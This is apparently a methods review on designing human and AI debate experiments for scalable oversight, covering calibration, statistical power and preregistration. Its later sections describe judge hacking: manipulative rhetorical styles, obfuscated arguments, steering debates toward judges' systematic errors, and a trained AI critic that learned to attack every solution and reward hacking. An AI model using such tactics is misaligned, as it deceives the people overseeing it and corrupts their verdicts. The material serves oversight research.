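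Selective accuracy is easier to explain to people who will use the verdicts. It is the accuracy of verdicts given with at least some minimum confidence. Reports should always give it with coverage, the share of verdicts that meet the minimum. Carro and colleagues pooled judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, and found that their verdicts were 61.3% accurate overall. Accuracy rose to 74.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the minimum to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of verdicts. Confidence after a debate was therefore informative, but about a quarter of the confident verdicts were still wrong.

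Accuracy among verdicts above a given confidence level can differ between debate and consultancy simply because judges used the confidence scale differently. A fairer comparison takes the same share of verdicts from each condition, such as the most confident 30%. Experimenters should choose that share before they see the results, or they may report whichever cutoff looks best.

### Reading the published figures

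Michael and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.11 for final verdicts in human debates, meaning that confidence differed from accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 in human consultancy. Judges in human debates tended to be too cautious when their confidence was below 90% and too sure above it. Verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were correct only 88% of the time, barely better than the 84% for all verdicts. This is the most worrying finding, because a developer would be most inclined to trust those verdicts.

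Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores for their judges of COVID-19 claims. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. Whether the judges' scores can fairly be compared with that baseline depends on how the researchers turned confidence into a probability. If they can, judges did slightly better after a debate than someone who knew nothing, and worse after a consultancy.

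On the judges' confidence scale of 0 to 100, a rating of 0 could mean "I am guessing", which is a 50% chance of being right. If the rating is read directly as a probability, however, it means the judge is certain to be wrong and should have picked the other answer. The two readings give very different scores.

| Rating of 30 out of 100 | Brier score if 30 means a 30% chance of being right | Brier score if 0 means guessing, so 30 means 65% |
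|---|---|---|
| Verdict correct | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Verdict wrong | 0.09 | 0.42 |

Rahman and colleagues plotted the ratings directly against accuracy, with perfect calibration on the diagonal, which suggests that they read a rating of 30 as 30%. If so, a judge who entered 50 every time would score 0.25, but one who entered 0 to admit to guessing would not. Judges who used the low end of the scale to express doubt would look worse calibrated than they were.

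On that direct reading, judges' ratings also scored worse than a constant rating would have, which is a more demanding comparison than 0.25. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, so entering 70 for every verdict would have scored 0.21, better than the actual 0.231. In consultancy, entering 60 every time would have scored 0.24, compared with the actual 0.335. The advantage of debate over consultancy probably holds, because judges used the same scale in both. But the claim that debate judges did better than 0.25 depends on a conversion that may not match what they meant by their ratings.

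The scale Carro and colleagues used, which ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", has the same ambiguity. This doesn't affect their selective accuracy, which requires only that higher ratings mean more confidence. Experimenters could also calculate selective accuracy from the seven-point scale Liu and colleagues used, but to calculate a Brier score or a calibration error, they would first have to decide what probability each point represents. Experimenters can avoid the problem by asking judges to divide 100% between the two answers, as Michael and colleagues did.

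### Why small studies look miscalibrated

Expected calibration error is biased upward in small studies, making judges look worse calibrated than they are. Chance alone will make accuracy in each group differ from confidence, and these gaps can't cancel out because the formula uses their absolute values.

Suppose that a perfectly calibrated judge gives 100 verdicts, 20 in each of five groups with confidence of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. In a group with true accuracy *a* and *n* verdicts, the average gap produced by chance is about

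0.8 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*).

| Confidence and true accuracy | Average gap from chance, with 20 verdicts |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.089 |
| 65% | 0.085 |
| 75% | 0.077 |
| 85% | 0.064 |
| 95% | 0.039 |

The average of these gaps is 0.07, so a perfectly calibrated judge would appear to be off by seven percentage points. Using ten groups instead of five would raise the average to about 0.10. Quadrupling the number of verdicts would halve it.

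With the same even spread of confidence, a perfectly calibrated judge would by chance show a calibration error of about 0.06 over the 154 human debates in the study by Michael and colleagues, and about 0.07 over the 96 human consultancies. The published errors are higher, at 0.11 and 0.17, so some of the miscalibration is probably real. The difference in sample size explains only a small part of the difference between the two published errors. Subtracting the chance error from the published one would overcorrect, because chance adds less to the total when the real gaps between confidence and accuracy are large.

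A short simulation gives a better benchmark. The experimenter keeps the confidence judges stated, draws a random outcome for each verdict as if that confidence were exactly right, and calculates the calibration error. Repeating this a few thousand times shows the range that perfectly calibrated judges would produce. An observed value inside that range is no evidence of miscalibration. The average Brier score doesn't have this bias, but the estimates of miscalibration and resolution calculated by splitting it into components do.

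### What to report together

No single number is enough, but a short set covers what a reader needs for each condition:

- Judge accuracy, which is the easiest figure to compare across studies.
- The average Brier score, alongside 0.25 for always saying 50% and the score for a constant confidence equal to the judges' accuracy. If judges were paid or ranked by a logarithmic score, report that too, with and without any charge for extra rounds.
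- A plot of accuracy against confidence that shows the number of verdicts in each group, with the expected calibration error and the simulated range for perfect judges.
- Selective accuracy and coverage at a cutoff chosen in advance, along with the share of all verdicts that were both wrong and at least 90% confident.
- The exact wording of the confidence question, the conversion to a probability, and what judges knew about how their answers affected their pay.

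Publishing each judge's stated probabilities and verdicts would let others recalculate all of these measures. It would also let them test a different conversion, which an average alone would not allow.

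## Sample size, assignment and statistical analysis

A 10-point difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy would matter to anyone choosing between them, but chance can produce or hide a difference that large in a small study. Michael and colleagues found 84% accuracy in 154 debates and 74% in 96 consultancies. Experimenters planning a similar comparison need to know how many sessions a reliable result requires.

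### How many sessions to collect

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% threshold for significance. If judges are right with probability *p*₁ in one condition and *p*₂ in the other, and all sessions are independent, each condition needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

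sessions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 84% against 74%, this is 7.84 × 0.3268 / 0.01, or about 256 sessions per condition.

Julian Michael has estimated that a debate between people takes about two person-hours. The last column of the table assumes the same figure for a consultancy.

| Accuracy in the two conditions | Sessions per condition | Person-hours in total |
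|---|---|---|
| 89% and 74% | 101 | 400 |
| 84% and 74% | 256 | 1,020 |
| 79% and 74% | 1,124 | 4,500 |
| 60% and 50% | 384 | 1,540 |

Detecting a 10-point gap would therefore take one person about six months of full-time work, and detecting a 5-point gap more than two years. Experiments with AI debaters take much less time. Judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues took 11 minutes per session, and at that rate 512 sessions would take about 94 hours.

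With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the study had about a 46% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap. Dividing the same 250 sessions equally would have raised this statistical power only to 50%.

Low power also makes statistically significant effect estimates too large on average. In a study of this size, the observed gap has to be at least about 10 points to be significant. If the true gap were 5 points, about 15% of such studies would find a significant advantage for debate, and the average observed gap in those studies would be about 13 points.

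The published p-value of 0.04 is also fragile. The counts that match it and the rounded percentages are 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies, which give p = 0.043. If one more debate had ended in a wrong verdict, p would have been 0.059 and the difference would not have counted as significant, although the evidence for debate would have been almost the same.

### Judges, questions and stories that repeat

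The formula assumes that session results are independent. This assumption fails when a judge takes part in several sessions, because a careful judge tends to be right in all of them. It also fails when sessions share a question, a story or a debater.

Michael and colleagues describe several connections between their sessions. Two or three people usually read each story, and everyone else judged a question about it. This saved reading time, but the same few debaters argued about the same story repeatedly. Some questions had more than one debate. Participants also joined and left during the study, and some worked much faster than others.

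The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two results are when they come from the same judge than when they come from different judges. It is 0 if the judge makes no difference and 1 if each judge is always right or always wrong. If a judge completes *m* sessions, each of them is correlated with *m* − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

This is the design effect. If all of a judge's sessions are in one condition, the experimenters have to multiply the number of sessions by the design effect to keep the same power. The table shows how many sessions per condition it takes to detect a difference between 84% and 74%.

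| Sessions per judge | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| 3 | 266 | 282 | 307 |
| 8 | 292 | 346 | 435 |
| 22 | 364 | 525 | 794 |
| 45 | 481 | 819 | 1,382 |

Extra sessions from the same judges eventually add almost no information. Sessions from *J* judges in a condition can never be worth more than *J*/ρ independent sessions. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.10 are therefore worth at most 100 independent sessions, even if each judges a thousand debates.

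A few judges can greatly affect a study's results. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, while the other judges were right in about 94 of 118, or 80%. Picking out the top two after seeing the results exaggerates how unusual they were, but if the study had happened not to recruit them, it might have reported a much smaller advantage for debate.

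The same formula applies to questions. Khan and colleagues' main test used each of its 47 questions about 20 times. Using each question in every condition prevents any one condition from getting easier questions. But if debate helps a lot on some questions and not on others, 47 is still a small sample of the questions people might ask.

### Modeling judges and questions

A mixed-effects model estimates the difference between conditions while allowing for these connections. For debate against consultancy, a suitable model is

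log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁*D* + *u*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ*D* + *v*_q,

where *p* is the probability of a correct verdict, and *D* is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy. The effect of debate is β₁. The other terms describe the particular judge and question: *u*ⱼ is the general skill of judge *j*, *s*ⱼ is how much more or less than average that judge gains from debate, and *v*_q is how easy question *q* is. The model treats these three as random draws and estimates how widely they vary, so it doesn't need a separate fixed estimate for every judge and question. If the study reuses stories, debaters or finished debates, each needs a similar term.

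Michael and colleagues fitted a model with terms for the judges but none for the questions. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained significant (p = 0.0487). The model's estimated accuracy for a typical judge was about 86% in debate and 75% in consultancy.

Its estimates also give a rough idea of ρ for future studies. Converted from the model's scale, they imply a correlation between sessions with the same judge of about 0.02 in human debates and 0.09 in human consultancies. Judges apparently varied more in how well they handled a lone adviser than in how well they judged a debate. A sample-size calculation that took ρ from debates alone would therefore give too small a sample.

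The researchers justified leaving out questions and stories with a separate check. If some stories were much easier to judge than others, results within a story should vary less than results overall. In human debates, the variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall, so they saw no clear sign of a problem. But a correlation of 0.05 between sessions on the same story would lower the variance within stories by only 5%, too little to notice with about three debates per story. Having few debates per story also limits how much such a correlation would raise the p-value, but even a small increase would push 0.0487 above 0.05. A correlation of 0.1 could raise it to about 0.06.

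Because consultancy started later, the same judge had more experience in one condition than in the other, and a term for judges cannot correct for this. Comparing only the sessions from June onward, when both conditions were running, would remove most of the difference but leave a smaller sample.

Experimenters can estimate the power of a design like this by simulation. They choose plausible values for the terms in the model, generate a few thousand artificial studies with the planned numbers of judges and questions, and count how often the analysis gives a significant effect. A small pilot gives only an imprecise estimate of ρ, so they should repeat the simulation with several values of ρ and base the sample size on one of the higher ones.

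### One condition per judge or both

In a between-subjects design, each judge sees only debates or only consultancies. In a within-subjects design, each judge sees both, which cancels out differences in general skill. Suppose that ρ is 0.05 and debate helps every judge equally. Detecting 84% against 74% would then take:

- 512 judges who each complete one session
- about 88 judges who each complete eight sessions in a single condition
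- about 61 judges who each complete four debates and four consultancies.

The advantage of the within-subjects design shrinks if some judges gain much more from debate than others. The design also introduces carry-over, in which earlier sessions change how people judge later ones. A judge who has just watched a debater expose a misleading quotation may question the next consultant more closely. Debate would then improve the consultancy results, and the measured gap between debate and consultancy would be too small.

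Counterbalancing means varying the order of the two conditions so that practice and fatigue affect both equally. The questions should also rotate, so that each appears in both conditions but no judge sees it twice. Four groups are enough for this.

| Group of judges | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debate, questions A | Consultancy, questions B |
| 2 | Debate, questions B | Consultancy, questions A |
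| 3 | Consultancy, questions A | Debate, questions B |
| 4 | Consultancy, questions B | Debate, questions A |

If the questions come from stories, both questions about a story should be in the same set, and each judge should see only one of them.

Counterbalancing removes the effect of practice if practice helps equally in both orders. It doesn't remove carry-over that works in only one direction, as when debates make judges more suspicious of consultants but consultancies don't change how they judge debates. The first half of the study avoids this problem because nobody has yet seen the other condition. Experimenters should report that half separately, although it has too few sessions to support firm conclusions on its own.

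Rahman and colleagues include a term for each judge in their statistical models, but the models can't separate the effect of debate from the effect of debate coming second, because every judge did consultancy first.

The between-subjects design of Carro and colleagues rules out carry-over, but the groups are comparable only if people are assigned to them at random. The paper describes random assignment to subtopics within each general topic, but not to debate or consultancy. It also reports that pay changed over the course of the study, which suggests that people were recruited for different conditions at different times. When each person does only one session, researchers can easily remove this doubt by recruiting everyone through a single link and having the software assign conditions at random.

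Liu and colleagues instead used a fixed schedule, with 20 judges planned for each of four ordinary debates and five for each of 64 debates in which one side used a manipulative style. For every story, each side used the manipulative style in the same number of debates, so an easy story could not make manipulation look more or less effective.

### Comparing one change with another

Carro and colleagues report in their abstract that debate improved accuracy (p = .028) "whereas the consultancy baseline" did not. This doesn't show that debate did significantly better than consultancy, though readers may take it that way, because one change can be significant and another not even when the two are nearly the same size.

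To show that debate helps more than consultancy, a study would have to test the difference between their effects directly. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points with debate and by 6 points with consultancy, each with a standard error of 4.5 points. The first change is significant (p = 0.03) and the second is not (p = 0.18), but the difference between them is only 4 points, with a standard error of 6.4, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53).

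Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only people who changed their answer. After a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. If debate had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time. Correcting for the many other tests in the paper raised the p-value to .028. After a consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

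This is good evidence that people's answers improved after a debate. The paper reports a direct comparison between its two versions of debate, but none between debate and consultancy for human judges. Readers can make that comparison from the published percentages, but the result depends on the method they use.

| Comparison | Advantage of debate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (53 of 92 against 39 of 80) | 8.9 points | −6 to +24 |
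| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | +2 to +36 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answers | about 12 points | −1 to +26 |

The methods disagree because the debate group started 10 points lower. Comparing final accuracy doesn't account for this gap, while comparing changes in accuracy overcorrects for it, because a group that starts low by chance has more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose. The adjusted comparison estimates how the two groups would have finished if the same share of each had started out right, and is usually the best choice. Its result favors debate but is also consistent with no difference. None of these methods can correct for other differences between the groups if people were not assigned at random.

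Adjusting for the first answer also makes the estimate more precise. Here it improved precision about as much as recruiting 19% more people would have, and it required only one extra question.

The uncertainty was predictable from the way Carro and colleagues planned their sample. They aimed for 80% power to detect an effect of *f* = 0.25, which researchers conventionally call medium. This measure divides the spread of the group averages by the spread of individual results. With two equal groups, the spread of the averages is half the gap between them. A verdict is either right (1) or wrong (0), so the spread of individual results is about 0.5 when accuracy is near 50%. The gap is therefore

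2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25,

or 25 percentage points. Few debate studies with human judges have found an advantage over consultancy anywhere near that large. The calculation was for a more complicated question, whether the differences among five conditions depend on prior beliefs, but it used the same scale. With 92 and 80 people, the power to detect a 10-point difference in final accuracy was only about 26%.

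Comparing subgroups can produce the same mistake. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate's advantage was significant only among judges with mainstream views, but a direct comparison of the advantage between the groups gave a ratio of 1.55 (95% interval 0.87 to 2.74). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the data fit anything from a slightly smaller advantage among mainstream judges to a much larger one. Testing whether an effect differs by 10 points between two equal subgroups takes about four times as many sessions as testing for a 10-point effect overall. In the example of 84% against 74%, that would be about 2,000 sessions.

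A real effect can also fail to reach significance when the sample is small. Liu and colleagues found that manipulative styles shifted verdicts in an analysis that pooled all four kinds. Each kind's estimate was between 7 and 11 points, but none was significant on its own because few judges saw any one kind. It would be wrong to conclude that jargon or logical fallacies had no effect on judges.

### What to preregister

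Researchers who have already seen the results can choose the comparison, the exclusions or the model that favors debate, often without noticing. Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. Liu and colleagues posted theirs on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive, and list their departures from it in an appendix. A plan for a debate experiment should settle at least these points:

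- **Primary outcome.** Name one comparison, one measure and the exact model, such as the accuracy of final verdicts in debate against consultancy, adjusted for first answers, with terms for judges and questions. Michael and colleagues had four conditions and therefore six possible comparisons, of which they report one as significant. Julian Michael has said that it was the main comparison from the start, but readers have no published plan to check. Rahman and colleagues controlled for political views when they modeled consultancy and for where people lived when they modeled debate, partly because a stepwise search had selected those variables. A plan would have fixed the same controls for both.
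- **Exclusions.** State who will be left out and why, using rules that somebody can apply without seeing the verdict. Liu and colleagues dropped 31 of 400 people who had failed a question about the story or read faster than 400 words per minute. A team expecting similar losses should recruit about 8% more people than it needs. The plan should also rule out deleting valid responses to balance the groups, since weighting can do the same job without losing data.
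- **Stopping rule.** Fix the number of sessions, or the points at which the team may look at the results and stop. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. A team that wants five looks can keep the overall chance at 5% by requiring p to be below about 0.016 each time.
- **Correction for multiple tests.** List the secondary tests and how the threshold will change. Holm's method compares the smallest of *k* p-values with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. A single primary test doesn't need a correction, which is a good reason to have only one.
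- **Smallest effect of interest.** Decide how large an advantage would justify the cost of a second debater, and choose the sample size to detect it. With 256 independent sessions per condition, the 95% interval around the result extends about 7 points either way. If such a study found no difference at all, it could rule out a 10-point advantage for debate but not a 5-point one. A team that would adopt debate for a 5-point gain needs the larger sample, or should say in advance that a null result won't settle the question.

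## Testing debaters who exploit the judge's weaknesses

A large, well-planned study can measure judge accuracy precisely and still mislead a developer who wants to use debate for training. Most experiments use debaters who know little about the judge, but training favors whatever wins most often, including tactics that work only because the judge makes predictable mistakes. Researchers call the use of these tactics judge hacking.

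Suppose a dishonest debater could use any of 20 tactics, and judges are 85% accurate against 19 of them but only 40% accurate against the last. If the debater picks at random, accuracy averages 83%. A debater trained against these judges will learn to use the last tactic every time, and accuracy will fall to 40%. In an experiment with 100 debates where tactics are picked at random, only about five would use that tactic, and the researchers might never notice the weakness.

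*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the same distinction between a checker's average performance and a limit on errors that holds whatever the AI system does. In one example, an organizer checks a conference schedule against a list of requirements. If the organizer picks the requirements at random, no argument can steer the check away from a conflict. But with 200 requirements and one conflict, the organizer has to check 190 of them for a 95% chance of finding it, while an honest opponent could point to it immediately. Debate is efficient because the debaters direct the judge's attention, but a dishonest debater can use this to direct it to the wrong place.

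No experiment can try every tactic. Researchers can either give debaters tactics that seem likely to work or train them to win and see which tactics the debaters learn.

### Detective debates with one manipulative side

Liu and colleagues gave debaters the tactics. In each debate about a detective story, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debater described the case, argued for its accusation and replied to the other. The judges saw only the debate.

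The researchers generated one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments and replies in a manipulative style, keeping the openings and the other side's turns unchanged. They used four styles:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to a fact from its opening and measures all later evidence against it.
- **Verbosity:** the debater makes a longer case with an additional supporting reason.
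- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on one of seven errors in reasoning, such as misrepresenting the opponent's claim.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or technical language.

With two versions of each style for each side, this made 64 manipulated debates and 4 ordinary ones. Each of the 369 judges read one debate.

If only the dishonest side had used these styles, a fall in accuracy would have had two possible explanations. The style might have attracted judges, or it might have confused them and made them guess. Applying it to each side in turn separates the two. Let *T* be judge accuracy when the true side uses the style, *F* accuracy when the false side uses it, and *N* accuracy when neither does. The pull toward the manipulative side is

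(*T* − *F*)/2,

and the change in average accuracy is

(*T* + *F*)/2 − *N*.

The published counts imply that *T* was about 60%, *F* about 43% and *N* about 51%. The pull was therefore 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). Average accuracy hardly changed, so a study that reported only the average would have missed the pull.

| Style | Pull toward the side using it | 95% interval |
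|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, and the data don't show that one works better than another (p = .956).

Only 30% of the judges who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulative side. Of all the judges who read one, 55% reported biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who read an ordinary debate. The judges who identified the manipulative side chose it less often than other judges did (48% against 63%, p = .014), but they were no more accurate, because that side was telling the truth in about half of the debates. Judges also answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

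### How far the detective study can be trusted

The evidence that presentation influenced verdicts is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Without manipulation, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker. This fell to 50% when the second speaker used a manipulative style, but it was also slightly lower, at 67%, when the first speaker used one. The estimate of 8.6 points is half the difference between the two manipulated conditions, so it gives the effect for each speaker only if manipulation helps both equally. Only 72 judges read a debate without manipulation, so the uneven pattern could be due to chance.

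The researchers also showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model switched toward the manipulative side and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much ordinary jargon or padding affects people. For safety research this selection is partly an advantage, since training would also select arguments that work. But it may have favored versions that made a better case for reasons unrelated to the intended style. A fairer control would rewrite the ordinary arguments just as many times and keep the version that moved the models most.

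Models are also an imperfect guide to what persuades people. In the four ordinary debates, models sided with the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts, while people usually did. Tactics selected for their effect on people might have a larger effect.

The verbose style added a relevant reason and more facts from the story, so a judge who moved toward the verbose side may have been responding sensibly to evidence. To test the effect of length alone, experimenters should restate the same evidence in more words.

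The study also gives only weak evidence that speaking order affects accuracy. Judges were 63% accurate when the true side spoke first and 41% accurate when it spoke second (p < .001), which Liu and colleagues interpret as an effect of order. But each story was run in only one order, with the true side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may reflect which stories were easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others. Even if order had no effect, randomly choosing which two stories had the true side first would pick the two easiest one time in six. The p-value is small because the test counts hundreds of judges, but the comparison depends on only four stories. Running every story in both orders would settle the question. The balanced schedule of manipulated debates,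 described earlier, protects the study's main result from this problem.

Advice to judges is also hard to test with so few stories. In a story about a stolen necklace, the decisive clue was heel marks in the carpet, and the tempting wrong suspect was a colonel with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, while the others were right 4 times out of 16. But in a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

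A follow-up should use dozens of stories and add debates in which both sides are manipulative. When an AI system trains against copies of itself, both debaters can learn the same tactics. The tactics might cancel out, or they might help the dishonest side more, since the honest side can already win on the evidence. Judges in the original study performed close to chance even without manipulation, so the follow-up also needs some stories that judges can usually solve.

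### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win against a judge who isn't swayed by style. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on OpenAI's debates about physics puzzles. Dishonest debaters could win these debates by using ambiguous language or by making obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

A mathematical example shows why this is hard to prevent. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The honest debater has run a standard test and knows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and finding one could take any computer too long. The judge doesn't understand the test. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater has to guess which. The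 debaters then divide the chosen half in the same way, and continue for about a thousand rounds until one number is left. If the honest debater guesses wrong even once, that number may not be a factor, in which case the judge checks it and sides with the dishonest debater.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know the factors either. In the earlier prime-counting example, Bob won because he could work out which half contained the error, but here nobody can. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument that an opponent calls flawed, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

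A low score for the honest side isn't enough to detect obfuscation, since the judge may have missed a good objection or the debater may have overlooked an easy one. An experiment can separate these causes with three additional steps:

1. Before the debate, ask the honest debater privately how sure they are of the answer and why.
2. After the debate, pay both debaters to identify the faulty step in the dishonest argument, with plenty of time to look.
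3. Give the argument to independent experts and record whether they find the mistake and how long it takes.

If the honest debater identified the mistake during the debate, the judge failed to recognize a good objection. If the experts find the mistake quickly but the honest debater didn't, the honest debater needed more skill. In the remaining cases, the honest debater has good reason to be sure the conclusion is false, but nobody can find the mistake. These are probably obfuscated arguments.

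Experimenters can also create the problem deliberately by inserting one mistake at a random place in arguments of 5, 20 and 80 steps, without telling either debater where it is. If debaters remain sure of the right answer but find the mistake less often in longer arguments, the rate of decline shows how quickly obfuscation becomes effective.

Giving each step to a different judge doesn't necessarily help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues that tried this. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their ratings of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

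### Two proposed remedies

Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination to deal with ambiguous language. A debater can question an earlier version of their opponent, from before the opponent knew which meaning of an ambiguous word would be most useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, that human debaters can only approximate this because they can't forget what has happened since. Experimenters can do this easily with AI debaters by questioning a copy that has seen only the earlier part of the transcript. A new study with human judges could therefore compare the same debates with and without cross-examination.

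*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way to counter obfuscated arguments. One AI system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability, so it doesn't need to identify the false one. The prover must then choose an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim. For the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each range some probability of containing a factor. A prover that can't locate the factors can't reliably show that any of these estimates is wrong.

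Under certain assumptions about stability, an honest debater can win this game using about as much computation as its opponent. Stability means that small changes in the estimates don't greatly change the conclusion. An argument that needs 1,000 independent steps to be true isn't stable. If the probability of each step drops from 100% to 99.9%, the probability that all of them are true drops to 37%. The honest side therefore needs a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, and it isn't clear how often one exists for real scientific questions.

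Guan and Hou ran the first test with trained language models in *When Debate Fails* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train models to play the game on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and found that the theory's assumptions systematically failed. AISI suggests trying the protocol with human participants. Such a study would first have to check that the human estimators can give well-calibrated probabilities, because otherwise a poor result might only mean that people are bad at the role.

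### Steering the dispute toward a judge's mistake

Another weakness of debates that divide a question into smaller ones is that the final verdict can depend on just one of them. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. It suggests that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk.

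Suppose a judge answers 99% of small questions correctly, and a long argument contains 1,000 of them. The judge would get about ten wrong. A dishonest debater who knows which ten can try to arrange the argument so that the dispute ends on one of them, in which case the judge's high average accuracy provides little protection.

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly wouldn't remove mistakes the judge makes every time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) therefore requires a protocol to be safe even when the judge's usual answer is wrong.

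An experiment can test whether dishonest debaters can exploit judges' recurring mistakes. Researchers would first have people answer a few hundred small questions with known answers, then repeat the questions a week later to find the mistakes that recur. In the main experiment, half of the dishonest debaters would receive a list of these mistakes. If they persuade new judges more often than the other dishonest debaters do, the judges share errors that debaters can exploit. If the list helps them persuade only the people whose mistakes are on it, the errors are specific to individuals, and choosing judges at random might offer some protection.

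AISI's list contains several other questions that an experimenter could study with manipulative debaters. The second column suggests a test for each.

| Question from AISI | Possible test in a debate experiment |
|---|---|
| Do small changes to the input greatly change the outcome? | Reword one statement without changing its meaning and count how many verdicts change |
| Does more time to reflect help or hurt? | Randomly vary the time before the verdict and measure the pull toward the manipulative side |
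| Can non-experts judge trustworthiness from features such as tone and confidence? | Compare judges who read the original debate with judges who read a plain paraphrase |
| Should training give more weight to confident raters? | Check whether confident verdicts are still more accurate when debaters have trained to win |
| Do raters ignore help from a weaker AI system, or follow it too closely? | Give some judges an assistant that flags manipulative passages, and make some of its flags wrong |

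Tone may help a judge recognize a human expert, but an AI debater can learn to imitate whatever tone the judge trusts. If a cue helps judges assess untrained debaters, researchers therefore need to test it again after the debaters are trained.

### What AI debaters learn when training rewards winning

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported in 2024 that training AI debaters to win made an AI judge 4 percentage points more accurate on reading questions. Training consultants to win produced no such benefit. The judge couldn't see the text and the debaters were assigned their answers, so the experiment didn't show what would happen if an AI system could choose its own.

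In newer experiments, one model proposes a solution and another criticizes it. The judge accepts or rejects the solution, and the critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects it. After training, a developer would normally use only the proposer's first answer, so the most important measure is how often that answer is correct. Judge accuracy matters mainly because it affects what the proposer learns.

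In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 versions of each solution to ten programming questions and selecting the ones the judge preferred. Without a critic, stronger selection made solutions more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Optimizing the critic as well brought small gains in accuracy that were not statistically significant.

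In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With this judge, the proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the correct answers.

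Meanwhile, the judge got much worse. After about 50 steps of training in the longer version of the debate, it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. It would agree that a solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

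The proposer could still improve because training compared several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are correct, only 35% of the judge's verdicts are right, but a correct solution is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward. Training can therefore still work when the judge is inaccurate. But if the critic eventually makes the judge reject everything, correct solutions earn no more reward than wrong ones, and the proposer learns nothing useful. The published results come from one training run per condition, and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the single-model comparison.

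*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments supply the training rewards. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Flash Lite model, which stayed fixed during training, acted as the judge.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
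|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's approval continued to rise, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

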